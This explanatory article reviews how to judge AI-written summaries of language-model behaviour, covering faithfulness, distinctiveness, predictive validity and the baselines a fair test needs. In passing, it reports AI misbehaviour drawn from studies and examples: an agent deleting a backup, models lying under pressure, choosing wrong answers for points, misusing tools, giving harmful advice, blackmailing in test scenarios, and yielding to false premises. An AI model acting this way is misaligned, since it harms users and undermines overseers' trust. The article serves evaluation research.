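A check that takes less effort is to have a judge model compare the claims with the data they came from. Kempf and colleagues call the share of claims it accepts the acceptance rate. This rate was usually higher for their clustering pipeline than for the sparse autoencoder, and much higher on the Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. A low rate suggests that a method invents differences. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because Gemini 2.5 Flash took the notes, wrote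 the claims and judged them, so it could accept its own misreading.

The judge was also inconsistent. Two passages of packing advice for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female reader. A claim about such an assumption could therefore pass or fail arbitrarily, even when the judge was given the right passage.

### Getting the proportions right

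A claim can pass all these checks and still give a false idea of how common a behaviour is. Kempf and colleagues claim that the Qwen model gives harmful advice and that it writes much shorter answers, and they word both claims the same way, without a term such as "often". But on the held-back prompts, the judge found the harmful advice in only 3.4% of answer pairs and the difference in length in 82.6%.

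Adding an adverb doesn't necessarily help. Another claim was that the Gemma model "frequently generates" confident but false information. The judge saw a difference of this kind in 26.5% of pairs, and in 72% of those it attributed the behaviour to the trained model. So it attributed the behaviour to the trained model in about 19% of all pairs and to the original in about 7%. Some readers would call that frequent, but others would have expected a much higher rate.

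The phrase "weak at" has the same problem. *EvalTree* (2025) defines a weakness profile as a list of abilities in plain language, and requires the evaluated model to do badly on questions that test each one. The user sets the threshold, so a strict user can count even 70% correct as a weakness. A report card has no such threshold, so the writer model applies a standard that the reader doesn't know.

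Counts depend on how the writer groups the cases, even though they look more exact. Chirkova and colleagues compared their system's groups with human ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real failures. It scored 0.73 when the researchers gave it reworded versions of known errors, so some of the disagreement must come from mistaken diagnoses made before the grouping step.

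The rest may be a matter of taste. For the pizza orders, the human annotator put wrong toppings and wrong variables in separate groups, while the system merged them into "Entity Mislabeling". Both groupings are sensible, but merging two medium-sized groups can produce a report's "most common problem" even when the subject's behaviour hasn't changed.

Longer records make counting harder. When Chirkova and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the diagnoses in one prompt, its score on the artificial data fell from 1 with 100 cases to 0.05 with 1,000. Their own method, which adds one case at a time to a running list of types, did better as the number of cases grew. A writer that counts well in a small sample may therefore produce nearly meaningless counts for a large one, in prose that reads just as well.

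### What a summary leaves out

The clearest case is VibeCheck's failure to report that GPT-3.5 may make up facts, which human annotators had found in the same material. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has a blind spot here, which would be understandable, since an invented reference looks like a real one unless the reader knows the literature or checks. But the clustering pipeline of Kempf and colleagues, which used Gemini, did report that both the Qwen and the Gemma model made up information.

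Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of VibeCheck can find different vibes, so the list from any single run may lack something that another run would have included.

Both methods tested by Kempf and colleagues missed the planted assumption that the user is a woman, but this case is different because the assumption hardly appeared in the outputs. The researchers later selected 513 especially suitable prompts from nearly 20,000 and still found no significant difference between the trained model and the original. A writer that reported the assumption from such answers would have been guessing. The summaries were faithful to the record here, but the record represented the model poorly, because the model did show the assumption on other prompts. Kempf and colleagues concede that their measures can score the differences a method reports but can't reveal the ones it misses.

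Some summaries omit a rare behaviour because the sample the writer saw contained no example of it. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of outputs, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour present in 1% of outputs and a sample of 60, this is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55.

| Share of outputs with the behaviour | None in 40 | None in 60 | None in 300 | None in 1,000 |
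|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.002 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.05 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

A report card draws on 40 answers. Even if none of them shows a particular fault, the true rate could be as high as 7%, because at that rate about one set of 40 in twenty would still be free of it. VibeCheck reads 60 pairs by default, but only the first 20 are a random sample, and the probability that those 20 contain no example of a behaviour with a rate of 1% is 0.82. A writer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one example needs about 300 outputs for a behaviour with a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for one with a rate of 0.1%.

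These figures optimistically assume that the writer notices and reports every example it sees. Huang and colleagues' clustering step left out between 32% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of each model's discovered failures as noise, so no description covers them. Many may be isolated slips with no pattern to describe, but job 131 would probably be left out too.

### What citations can repair

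Some tools, such as Docent, can make the writer cite the passages behind each statement. This helps most with claims that are simply false. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), another study of the notes agents write for themselves, describes a run in which the summary recorded "Jennifer Powell: $531.00". The amount didn't match the transactions the agent had retrieved, but the agent used it in its final total. With a link to the transactions, a reader could have spotted the error quickly.

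A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim attached to it. In the same study, language models traced the causes of 44 failed runs, and a script checked that every quoted entry and action existed in the logs. The script couldn't check whether the record supported a summary entry, which required judgement. Two independent rounds of annotation agreed well on this, matching in 40 of the 44 runs.

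Citations give less support to claims about how often a behaviour occurs. If a summary says the model "often asks for clarification" and quotes three passages, they show that it happened three times, but the reader still needs to know how many transcripts there were and in how many of them a question would have made sense. That requires a count over the whole collection, such as Docent's rubrics provide, and a person should still check a sample of the judge model's verdicts.

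Citations don't help readers detect omissions, because a missing sentence has no source to look up. The summary of the 200 jobs could link every statement to a dozen transcripts and still not mention the deleted backup. The obvious remedy is a separate pass that examines every transcript for serious or irreversible harm and lists each case individually, however rare. This would probably find job 131, since deleting a backup is an obvious harm to check for. It would work less well for a kind of damage that nobody had thought to look for.

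## Discrimination: whether the summary fits one model and not another

A summary has to fit its subject better than it fits other models. "This assistant is helpful and well organised, but it sometimes makes errors" is true of almost every chatbot on the market, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. A better fit isn't enough to make a summary useful, though, because it can distinguish its subject by something trivial, such as a habit of opening answers with "Certainly!".

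It is easy to write a description that fits many models. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.1 score 18 models' answers to 21 prompts and write a narrative report on each model. Each report drew on a personality type modelled on the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types. Eleven models were typed as "The Inspector" and five as "The Executive", so two models picked at random would share a type 42% of the time. The labels may be accurate, since training tends to reward clear, factual and decisive answers, but they do little to distinguish the models.

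The same reports drew on a more useful sycophancy score. One prompt assumes that the Earth is flat and asks for a drone route to the "ice wall" of Antarctica. The larger models' scores for resisting such false premises ranged from 1.00 for Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Opus 4.1 (which was also the judge) to 0.25 for Grok 4. A sentence about this result would distinguish Grok 4 from the others and tell users something they would want to know.

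Trivial differences can separate models just as well. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, a classifier still identified the source 88.9% of the time. Claude, for example, used "the" and "and" much less often than the others. A summary that reported only this difference in word use would be accurate and highly distinctive, but not useful.

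### Matching cards to answers

Ratings of how informative a summary is don't show whether it is specific to one model. Yang and colleagues collected 230 ratings from 18 volunteers, who on average gave card excerpts more than 4 out of 5 for informativeness. But each volunteer saw an excerpt about one model next to that model's answer, so a description that fitted every model might have scored just as high.

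Their main test of specificity, contrastive accuracy, works like this:

1. Take two subject models and the report card for each.
2. Draw a quiz of three questions that the writer never saw, and collect both models' answers.
3. Show a grader the questions, the two sets of answers and the two cards, and ask which model wrote which set. The prompt tells the grader to rely only on the cards.
4. Repeat with the order reversed, and average the results.

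The grader makes one decision for the whole quiz, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues used nine models, which makes 72 pairs if each pair counts once in each order. They ran 120 quizzes per pair, giving 8,640 samples for every topic. The grader was Llama 3.1 405B.

They compared the cards with two baselines. The few-shot baseline again replaces each card with up to four sample answers. The constant baseline marks the quiz with an answer key and attributes the better set of answers to whichever model scores higher on the topic overall, without using a card or a grader. It breaks ties at random.

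| Topic | Report cards | Few-shot | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| College mathematics | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| AI risk: consent to harmful changes | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| AI risk: short-term reward | 80% | 95% | 60% |

The first four topics come from MMLU. The fifth set tests whether a model would agree to changes that make it less helpful, harmless or honest, and the sixth tests whether it prefers a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

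In physics, the cards did far better than sample answers. But across the study's seven MMLU topics, they were only 0 to 3 points ahead of the constant baseline. The standard errors were below one point, so the three-point leads in mathematics and physics are probably real, while the one-point leads in chemistry, machine learning and world history could be chance. In this test, a card of several hundred words was therefore only slightly more helpful than knowing which model scores higher.

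### How far a score alone can go

The constant baseline does so well because even a short quiz reveals a fair amount about which model is stronger. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%. If the questions are independent, the probability of k right answers out of three is

P(k) = C(3, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁻ᵏ,

where p is the model's accuracy and C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from three.

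| Right answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.512 |
| Model B | 0.064 | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0.216 |

Model A gets the higher score with probability

0.096 × 0.064 + 0.384 × (0.064 + 0.288) + 0.512 × (0.064 + 0.288 + 0.432) ≈ 0.543.

The probability of a tie is the sum of the products in each column, about 0.305. The baseline is right whenever A scores higher and in half of the ties:

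0.543 + 0.305 / 2 ≈ 0.695.

It matches about 70% of quizzes correctly without information about the kinds of mistakes either model makes. With one question instead of three, it would match 60% correctly. If the models tend to fail on the same hard questions, the three-question figure rises to at most 74%.

The example also helps interpret a three-point lead. About 30% of its quizzes are ties, so a grader that used the details in the cards to settle 60% of those correctly instead of 50% would gain three points overall. A remark about Newton's third law could help settle a tie in which both models get two questions right but miss different ones.

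The cards may have contributed more than the lead over the constant baseline suggests, because that baseline used the answer key, while the grader had to work out which answers were right. A closer comparison would give the same grader the two models' percentages instead of their cards.

Yang and colleagues also found that the cards worked better for pairs of models with a larger gap in skill, as one would expect if much of the accuracy comes from differences in overall quality. The choice of grader matters even more. In a smaller experiment with five subject models and four topics, Llama 3 8B matched 43% to 49% of quizzes correctly, no better than chance, while Llama 3.1 405B matched 70% to 84%. Showing the grader only one of the two cards lowered accuracy by seven to nine percentage points. A contrastive accuracy of 70% therefore means little unless the reader knows the grader, the length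 of the quiz and the models compared.

### Taking the style away

On the two risk sets, the cards scored 18 and 20 points above the constant baseline but well below the sample answers. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap with the sample answers partly to the subjects' distinctive phrasing, such as "As an AI language model", which the sample answers include and the cards were meant to leave out.

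To test the explanation, the researchers "de-stylised" the quiz answers, removing the style and keeping the content. For MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased each answer under instructions to disguise its author. Paraphrasing wasn't enough for the risk sets, so the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final choice. In one example, a user tells Llama 3 8B to stop helping people who mention that they are vegan. The model writes that it is "a bit hesitant", explains at some length and then agrees, and the de-stylised version reduces this answer to "(A)".

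With de-stylised answers, the cards had the highest accuracy, and the few-shot baseline's accuracy fell much more than theirs. This is good evidence that the cards describe more than verbal habits, because a grader can't match a bare "(A)" to a card unless the card conveys what the model tends to choose.

The comparison with sample answers is less clear. Yang and colleagues describe reducing the quiz answers to single letters but not the samples, so the few-shot grader may have had to compare full paragraphs with letters. Deleting the reasoning also removed some behaviour that a reader might care about. Llama 3 8B hesitated before agreeing to a discriminatory instruction, but its answer became "(A)", as would the answer of a model that agreed at once.

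A paraphrased answer can still reveal which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers of their five chat models, and a classifier trained on the paraphrases identified the source 91.4% of the time. With one-paragraph summaries of the answers, accuracy was still 58.1%. A grader with only a card would find fewer of these clues than a classifier trained on thousands of examples. Still, much of what identifies a model must be in what its answers include, such as how much background they give, and it is hard to say whether that is style or content.

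### When formatting does most of the work

Dunlap and colleagues report a similar measure for VibeCheck, called model-matching accuracy. It is the share of unseen answer pairs for which VibeCheck's classifier correctly guesses which model wrote which answer, using the judges' scores on about ten vibes. Random guessing again gives 50%, but the results aren't comparable with those for report cards, because the classifier learns from labelled examples and the grader of a report card isn't given any.

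| Task | Models | Accuracy | Leading differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% | Friendliness, bold and italics, humour, comments on ethics |
| Mathematics problems | GPT-4o against Llama 3 405B | 97% | Labelled steps, headings, length of explanation |
| Image captions | GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | Storytelling and mood against literal description |
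| News summaries | TNLG v2 against Command X | 71% | Introductions and conclusions, examples |

On the arena conversations, a stock list of ten vibes that GPT-4o had written in advance reached 72%. VibeCheck's own list reached 69% after one round of discovery and 80% after three, so reading the answers did turn up something that the stock list lacked.

The mathematics result is nearly perfect, but Dunlap and colleagues used only problems that both models had solved. Knowing that Llama puts its work under headings like "Step 1" and explains too much is useful for designing a homework app, but not for deciding which model to trust with a harder problem. The arena list is more informative. Besides formatting, it includes the finding that Llama 3 comments on ethics much less than its rivals, which a company might want to know before deploying it to customers.

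The 80% doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed, and formatting alone can often identify the model. When Sun and colleagues replaced every word in the answers with "xxx" and kept only the headings, lists, bold type and similar marks, a classifier still picked the right model out of five 73.1% of the time. Refitting VibeCheck's classifier without the formatting vibes would show how well the other vibes tell the models apart.

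### Testing one claim at a time

A matching score covers a whole summary, so it can't show which sentences are distinctive. Kempf and colleagues test each difference claim separately on their 500 held-out prompts. The frequency f is the share of answer pairs that the judge thinks the claim applies to, and the accuracy acc is the share of those pairs in which the claim names the right model.

VibeCheck's separation score combines the two. Since each pair counts as 1, −1 or 0, the average works out as

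sep = f × (2 acc − 1).

The claim that the retrained Qwen model gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of pairs (17 of 500), so its separation score would be 0.034. A claim that applied to every pair but was correct for only 51.7% of them would get the same score, though it would be almost worthless. VibeCheck discards anything below 0.05, so it would drop both claims, even though the first is the most important fact about the Qwen model. A filter that keeps only frequent differences between two models will tend to remove rare but serious behaviour.

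Kempf and colleagues also warn that a claim can be too broad to be useful ("produces better responses") or too narrow, like the one about pipe characters. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, and found differences as narrow as the "were" in "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Such findings may interest people who build models, but a list of them would give most readers little idea of how either model behaves.

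### Newer models and closer rivals

The studies of report cards and VibeCheck both used models from 2024 or earlier, and some differences between models have shrunk since then. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used 500 prompts to compare GPT-4o with successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3 Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models still differed in their use of bold and italics, but they raised ethical considerations to a fairly similar degree and had converged in how much they complimented the user. A remark about ethical commentary helped to distinguish Llama 3 from its rivals in 2024, but would hardly distinguish these three families.

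Findeis and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the public release and an experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena. They calculated the strength of each trait by taking the kappa agreement between which answer showed more of the trait and which came from the arena version, then multiplying it by the share of pairs with a clear verdict. Out of a maximum of 1, the arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. A summary based on its answers could have been faithful and distinctive but still misled anyone who downloaded the public version.

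The recent study most similar to the matching test used texts written by models rather than summaries of their behaviour. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed current models a single story, news article or opinion piece by one of 34 models and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight labs, the best result was 35%. Naming the exact model version was far harder, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

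The original card test is harder to repeat with a current grader, because if the grader recognises Claude's answers and guesses that a card describes Claude, it can match the two even if the card is poor. The instruction to rely only on the cards may not prevent this. One control would be to give the grader the models' names instead of the cards and see whether it does just as well.

Desai and colleagues also compiled a profile of each lab's writing from the reasons the models gave for their guesses. They list a trait only if a model cited it for at least a quarter of the lab's texts of a given type, and at least 15 percentage points and 1.5 times more often than for any other lab. Some of the traits are trivial, such as GPT models' use of curly quotation marks and Claude's spaces around dashes. Others would matter to an editor, such as Gemini models' habit of inventing named sources and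 quotations in news articles, and GPT models' habit of pointing out gaps in the evidence instead of filling them.

A summary can distinguish a model from some models but not from others. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and noted the same dry wit in them. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Chinese labs trained models on Claude's outputs. A summary of Claude that mentions its dry wit might separate it from GPT and Gemini but not from Kimi K3.

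Users deciding whether to upgrade need a summary that distinguishes two versions of the same model, which is the hardest case for matching. Kempf and colleagues found tables in 0.7% of answers from one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 13.9% from the other. Although this is a twentyfold difference, most answers from either version contain no table, so a grader using only this difference would match answers to versions correctly about 57% of the time when given one answer from each, and about 67% when given three from each.

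## Predictive validity: whether the summary foretells behaviour on new inputs

A behavioural summary has predictive validity if it helps a reader predict what the subject model will do with inputs the writer model never saw. A faithful summary may still lack it, because every sample contains some patterns that are due to chance, and a writer model looking for patterns will tend to report them.

An invented report card shows how easily this happens. Suppose a subject gets 60% of physics questions right whatever the sub-topic, so it has no particular strengths or weaknesses. The writer sees three questions on each of 12 sub-topics. If the questions are independent, the subject fails all three on a given sub-topic with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. The probability that this happens on at least one of the twelve is

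1 − (1 − 0.064)¹² ≈ 0.55.

The same calculation gives a 95% chance of at least one sub-topic with three right answers. The writer will therefore nearly always have a topic to praise and, more than half the time, one to warn about. Both remarks would match the record, but the subject would get 60% of new questions right in either topic.

The quizzes used to measure contrastive accuracy also use questions the writer never saw. But the grader sees the subject's answers and only has to match them to a card, which is easier than predicting them.

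### How new the input is

A new input may be another prompt of the same kind, such as a forty-first physics question. It may also be a different kind of task, as when a reader of the physics card wants to predict how the model would do as a tutor. The hardest case is deployment, where users choose the tasks, conversations run long, and the model may have tools and instructions that no tester tried.

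*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) separates the first two cases. It examines whether an observer can infer a model's beliefs from some of its responses and use those beliefs to predict the rest. In one test the observer predicts the model's decisions from its probability estimates, and in another it predicts the estimates from the decisions. The most demanding version fits the predictor on two domains and tests it on a third. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so predicting them took less information about each setting. This is encouraging for summaries, since a writer never sees every setting, although the observer here works from the responses themselves, not a prose account of them.

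To test whether a summary predicts behaviour in deployment, researchers would have to write it before the model's launch and compare it with the logs afterwards. Yang, Dunlap, Kempf and their colleagues did not do this with any of their summaries, and there may be no published study that does. The closest alternative is to use prompts that real people once typed, such as those in WildChat. Even these prompts can miss a behaviour. One Gemma model had a planted assumption about the user's gender that went undetected on WildChat but showed up in a question about wedding clothes.

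### Difference claims on held-out prompts

Difference claims are the easiest part of a summary to test on new prompts, because each one makes a definite prediction about which model will do more of something. Kempf and colleagues scored each claim on their 500 held-out prompts by its frequency (how often it applies) and its accuracy (how often it is right when it applies).

Jiang and colleagues used a single net figure, the percentage of pairs on which a claim is right minus the percentage on which it is wrong. Like VibeCheck's separation score, this figure doesn't show how reliable a claim is when it applies. In an example by Kempf and colleagues, a claim that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right nets 10 percentage points, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. With 500 pairs, the second claim's true accuracy could be as low as 51%.

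The claim that the retrained Qwen model gives harmful advice is a real example of a claim that rarely applies, with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. But the accuracy is based on only 17 pairs, and a claim that was right 84% of the time in the long run would still be right on all 17 about one time in twenty. The frequency depends on the prompts. WildChat covers many subjects, and this model was retrained on risky financial advice, so a bank's customers might well get harmful answers much more often than 3.4% of the time.

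Both figures also depend on the judge, so Kempf and colleagues checked one claim against a direct count. The judge found that the claim about tables in the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite applied to 11.4% of the held-out pairs and was right in 96.5% of those. The direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, so only one version should have used a table in about 13% to 15% of pairs. The judge was therefore close but probably missed a few. Tables are easy to spot, and the judge may do worse with a claim such as that the stable version prefers a "narrative-driven presentation".

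Claims about the two Gemini releases held up less well. Claims about the specially trained Qwen and Gemma models averaged above 87% accuracy, but those about the Gemini releases averaged 63.4% with the clustering pipeline and 72.3% with the sparse autoencoder. The clustering pipeline's average claim about Gemini therefore pointed to the wrong version in more than a third of the pairs it applied to. Kempf and colleagues suggest that differences between the releases are subtler or depend more on context. A tendency that holds 63% of the time is still real, but "the preview structures its answers more" sounds more reliable than that. Most readers of such summaries will be comparing ordinary releases, so the lower figures are more relevant.

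### Predicting rates from a record

A reader often needs to know where a model will misbehave and how often, not just which of two models misbehaves more. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 15 ways of predicting this for 12 model configurations. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

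Six of the nine evaluations measured knowledge, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure, demographic bias, and misusing tools under pressure. Two put the model at an airline's customer service desk, where it might break the company's rules or hand the customer over to a human. The last put models in extreme scenarios where they could, for example, resort to blackmail.

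Each evaluation has a set of conditions, with a measured rate for each. In the test of giving in to users, a condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. A predictor estimates the rate ŷᵢ for each condition i, and its score is the Pearson correlation with the measured rates yᵢ:

r = Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)(yᵢ − m) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − m̂)² · Σ(yᵢ − m)²],

where m̂ and m are the averages of the predicted and measured rates. An r of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means they are no help. A predictor that gives the same answer for every condition also scores 0. The correlation therefore rewards knowing where a model behaves worst, and ignores whether the overall level is right.

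Even a perfect predictor wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain noise. In the test of giving in to users, each subject had only 20 questions. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, by simulating pairs of repeat measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. If the repeats correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a predictor that scores 0.4 has reached half of it. They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of configuration and evaluation, nine because the model never showed the behaviour and six because the noise was too great.

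| Who or what predicts | Information used | Average r | Typical share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0% |
| The subject, about AI agents in general | The same description | 0.16 | 16% |
| The subject, about itself | Its own measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 | 23% |
| The subject, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 | 27% |
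| An outside analyst | The subject's measured rates under other conditions | 0.28 to 0.30 | 34% to 37% |
| The average behaviour of other models | Their measured rates under the same conditions | 0.53 | 69% |

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, is the closest thing in the study to a writer of behavioural summaries. It received the subject's name and a list of conditions with their measured rates, then forecast the rates under new conditions. Given the same record, the analyst did better than the subject by about 0.10 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.19. The subject's unaided description of itself was close to worthless. An outsider with a record is therefore a better guide to how a model will behave than the model's own account, although neither predicted very well.

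This evidence is relevant to summaries but indirect, because the analyst forecast the rates itself rather than writing a summary for someone else to use. Turning a list of rates into prose would probably lose some precision, and a reader could lose more. But the analyst saw only rates, and a writer with the full transcripts might notice why the subject gave in to some users and not others, which could help predict behaviour under new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model by now, so a current one might forecast more accurately from the same list.

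The analyst's success varied widely by task. In its better-known variant (a single block of text), r was 0.68 for lying under pressure, 0.55 for chasing points, 0.45 for giving in to users, 0.22 for misuse of tools and 0.12 for knowledge. It was close to zero for demographic bias and for breaking the airline's rules. The analyst has no score for the blackmail scenarios because Blandfort and Pawar used all of them for testing and left none for it to learn from.

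Other models' average behaviour beat the analyst on seven of the eight evaluations they shared. The exception was the airline's rules, where both were useless (0.04 for the analyst and −0.09 for the average) and there were only seven test conditions. This wasn't an even contest, because the average uses other models' results under the very conditions in question, whereas the analyst had to extrapolate from different ones. Blandfort and Pawar included it mainly to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own. If r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling, the share specific to the model is roughly

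1 − (r_pool / c)².

This came to about 4% for knowledge, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. A summary of how one model's knowledge varies by subject would therefore add very little to what a reader could learn from any other model. There was much more to learn about each model's rule-breaking, but the analyst's forecasts captured almost none of it.

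The best predictor for the blackmail scenarios was a new test. Another model invented scenarios from a general description, and the researchers ran the subjects through them and counted the bad outcomes. This gave an r of 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the average of other models, but the same method averaged only 0.14 across all nine evaluations.

### Whether a description helps its reader predict

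The analyst in that study did not share its findings with a reader, so the study did not test whether a prose summary helps a reader predict behaviour. Researchers who study explanations test this with a method called simulatability testing. The reader, a person or another language model, predicts what a model will do, once with a text about the model and once without it, and any improvement is attributed to the text.

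Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one set, the subject model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A reader model then predicts the subject's decision on a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

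gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the reader's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so all of them produced explanations that helped on average.

These were the subjects' own explanations of single decisions, so they are quite unlike behavioural summaries. But Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had reached the same decision. The gains were still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the subjects' own explanations, so another model's explanation can evidently help a reader. The result is more awkward for writers of summaries, because these models had no record of the subject to work from, only the same decision, and most of the benefit must therefore have come from reasoning that many models have in common.

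Some explanations were misleading. For about 5% to 15% of them, depending on the subject model, all five reader models made wrong predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue. A summary that repeated the explanation would mislead readers in just the cases where they needed it.

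The gain also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and models predict answers to yes/no questions. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for a weaker model reader but only 0.15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

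### Readers that don't need the text

A more basic problem is that a model reader may work out the answer without using the text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The classifier was right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet readers that were told only the task and the possible labels scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

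To get 0.7 on such a test, a reader must predict at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because a perfect score on the other half contributes only 0.5. The readers had seen none of those mistakes, so they presumably found the same texts confusing and made the same errors.

Explanations added little to these scores. Poché and colleagues compared two accounts of what one classifier associated with dentists. One mentioned teeth and dentistry, and the other listed words like "professor" as evidence against the profession. Readers averaged 0.712 with either account when choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the readers ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on a harder task with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where readers had less chance of guessing correctly.

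Hiding the labels doesn't solve the problem. When the professions became "Class_0" and "Class_1", the most successful explanation revealed which label stood for which profession but nothing about how the classifier worked.

A strong reader who has to predict whether Llama 3 70B will solve a physics problem can judge how hard the problem is, and would often be right without reading the model's report card. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the model under study makes mistakes, because these reveal more about that particular model. The best questions for testing a report card would be those on which the model behaves differently from what a well-informed reader would expect without the card.

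Karvonen and colleagues' system, CHIVE, finds such cases by looking for unexpected behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. The summary "relies on the names of parameters over the arithmetic" would help a reader predict the effect of the new names, whereas "makes occasional mistakes when explaining code" would be faithful but wouldn't help. Sentences that include the circumstances of a behaviour are more useful for prediction and easier to prove wrong.

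### The baselines a fair test needs

A reader's accuracy with a summary means little without a baseline. The minimum baseline is the same reader's accuracy without the summary, with everything else unchanged, including whether the reader is told the subject's name. A recent model's training data may include a good deal about Llama 3 70B, and any accuracy that comes from that data shouldn't be credited to the summary.

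The test also needs a generic summary of how AI assistants behave, which should match the real summary in length and layout. A writer could produce it from the mixed answers of many models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, show why this comparison matters. They gave a reader the step-by-step reasoning behind a model's answer to one question about a passage, and asked it to predict the model's answer to another. Reasoning by Llama 3 8B improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points. It also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

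With both baselines, the total improvement splits into two parts:

A_own − A_none = (A_generic − A_none) + (A_own − A_generic).

Suppose a reader correctly predicts a model's behaviour on new inputs 70% of the time with no summary, 76% with a generic summary of AI assistants and 78% with a summary of that model. Six of the eight points gained come from general knowledge about AI assistants, so only the other two are a reason to commission a summary of that model.

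The last comparison is with the average behaviour of other models. This baseline predicts that the subject will respond to each new prompt as most other models did, so it needs no reader. If it is right 80% of the time, anyone who has the other models' results should start from those. The summary might still improve the predictions, which can be tested by giving the reader the other models' results with and without it. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar check on the subjects' predictions about themselves. Once they controlled for the average of other models, predictions from a bare description added nothing detectable, and predictions from the exact test questions added a little (a partial correlation of 0.12).

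That average is available only if someone has already run other models on the same prompts. Such results may not exist for a company's private workflow or a new task, in which case a summary has to beat only the other two baselines.

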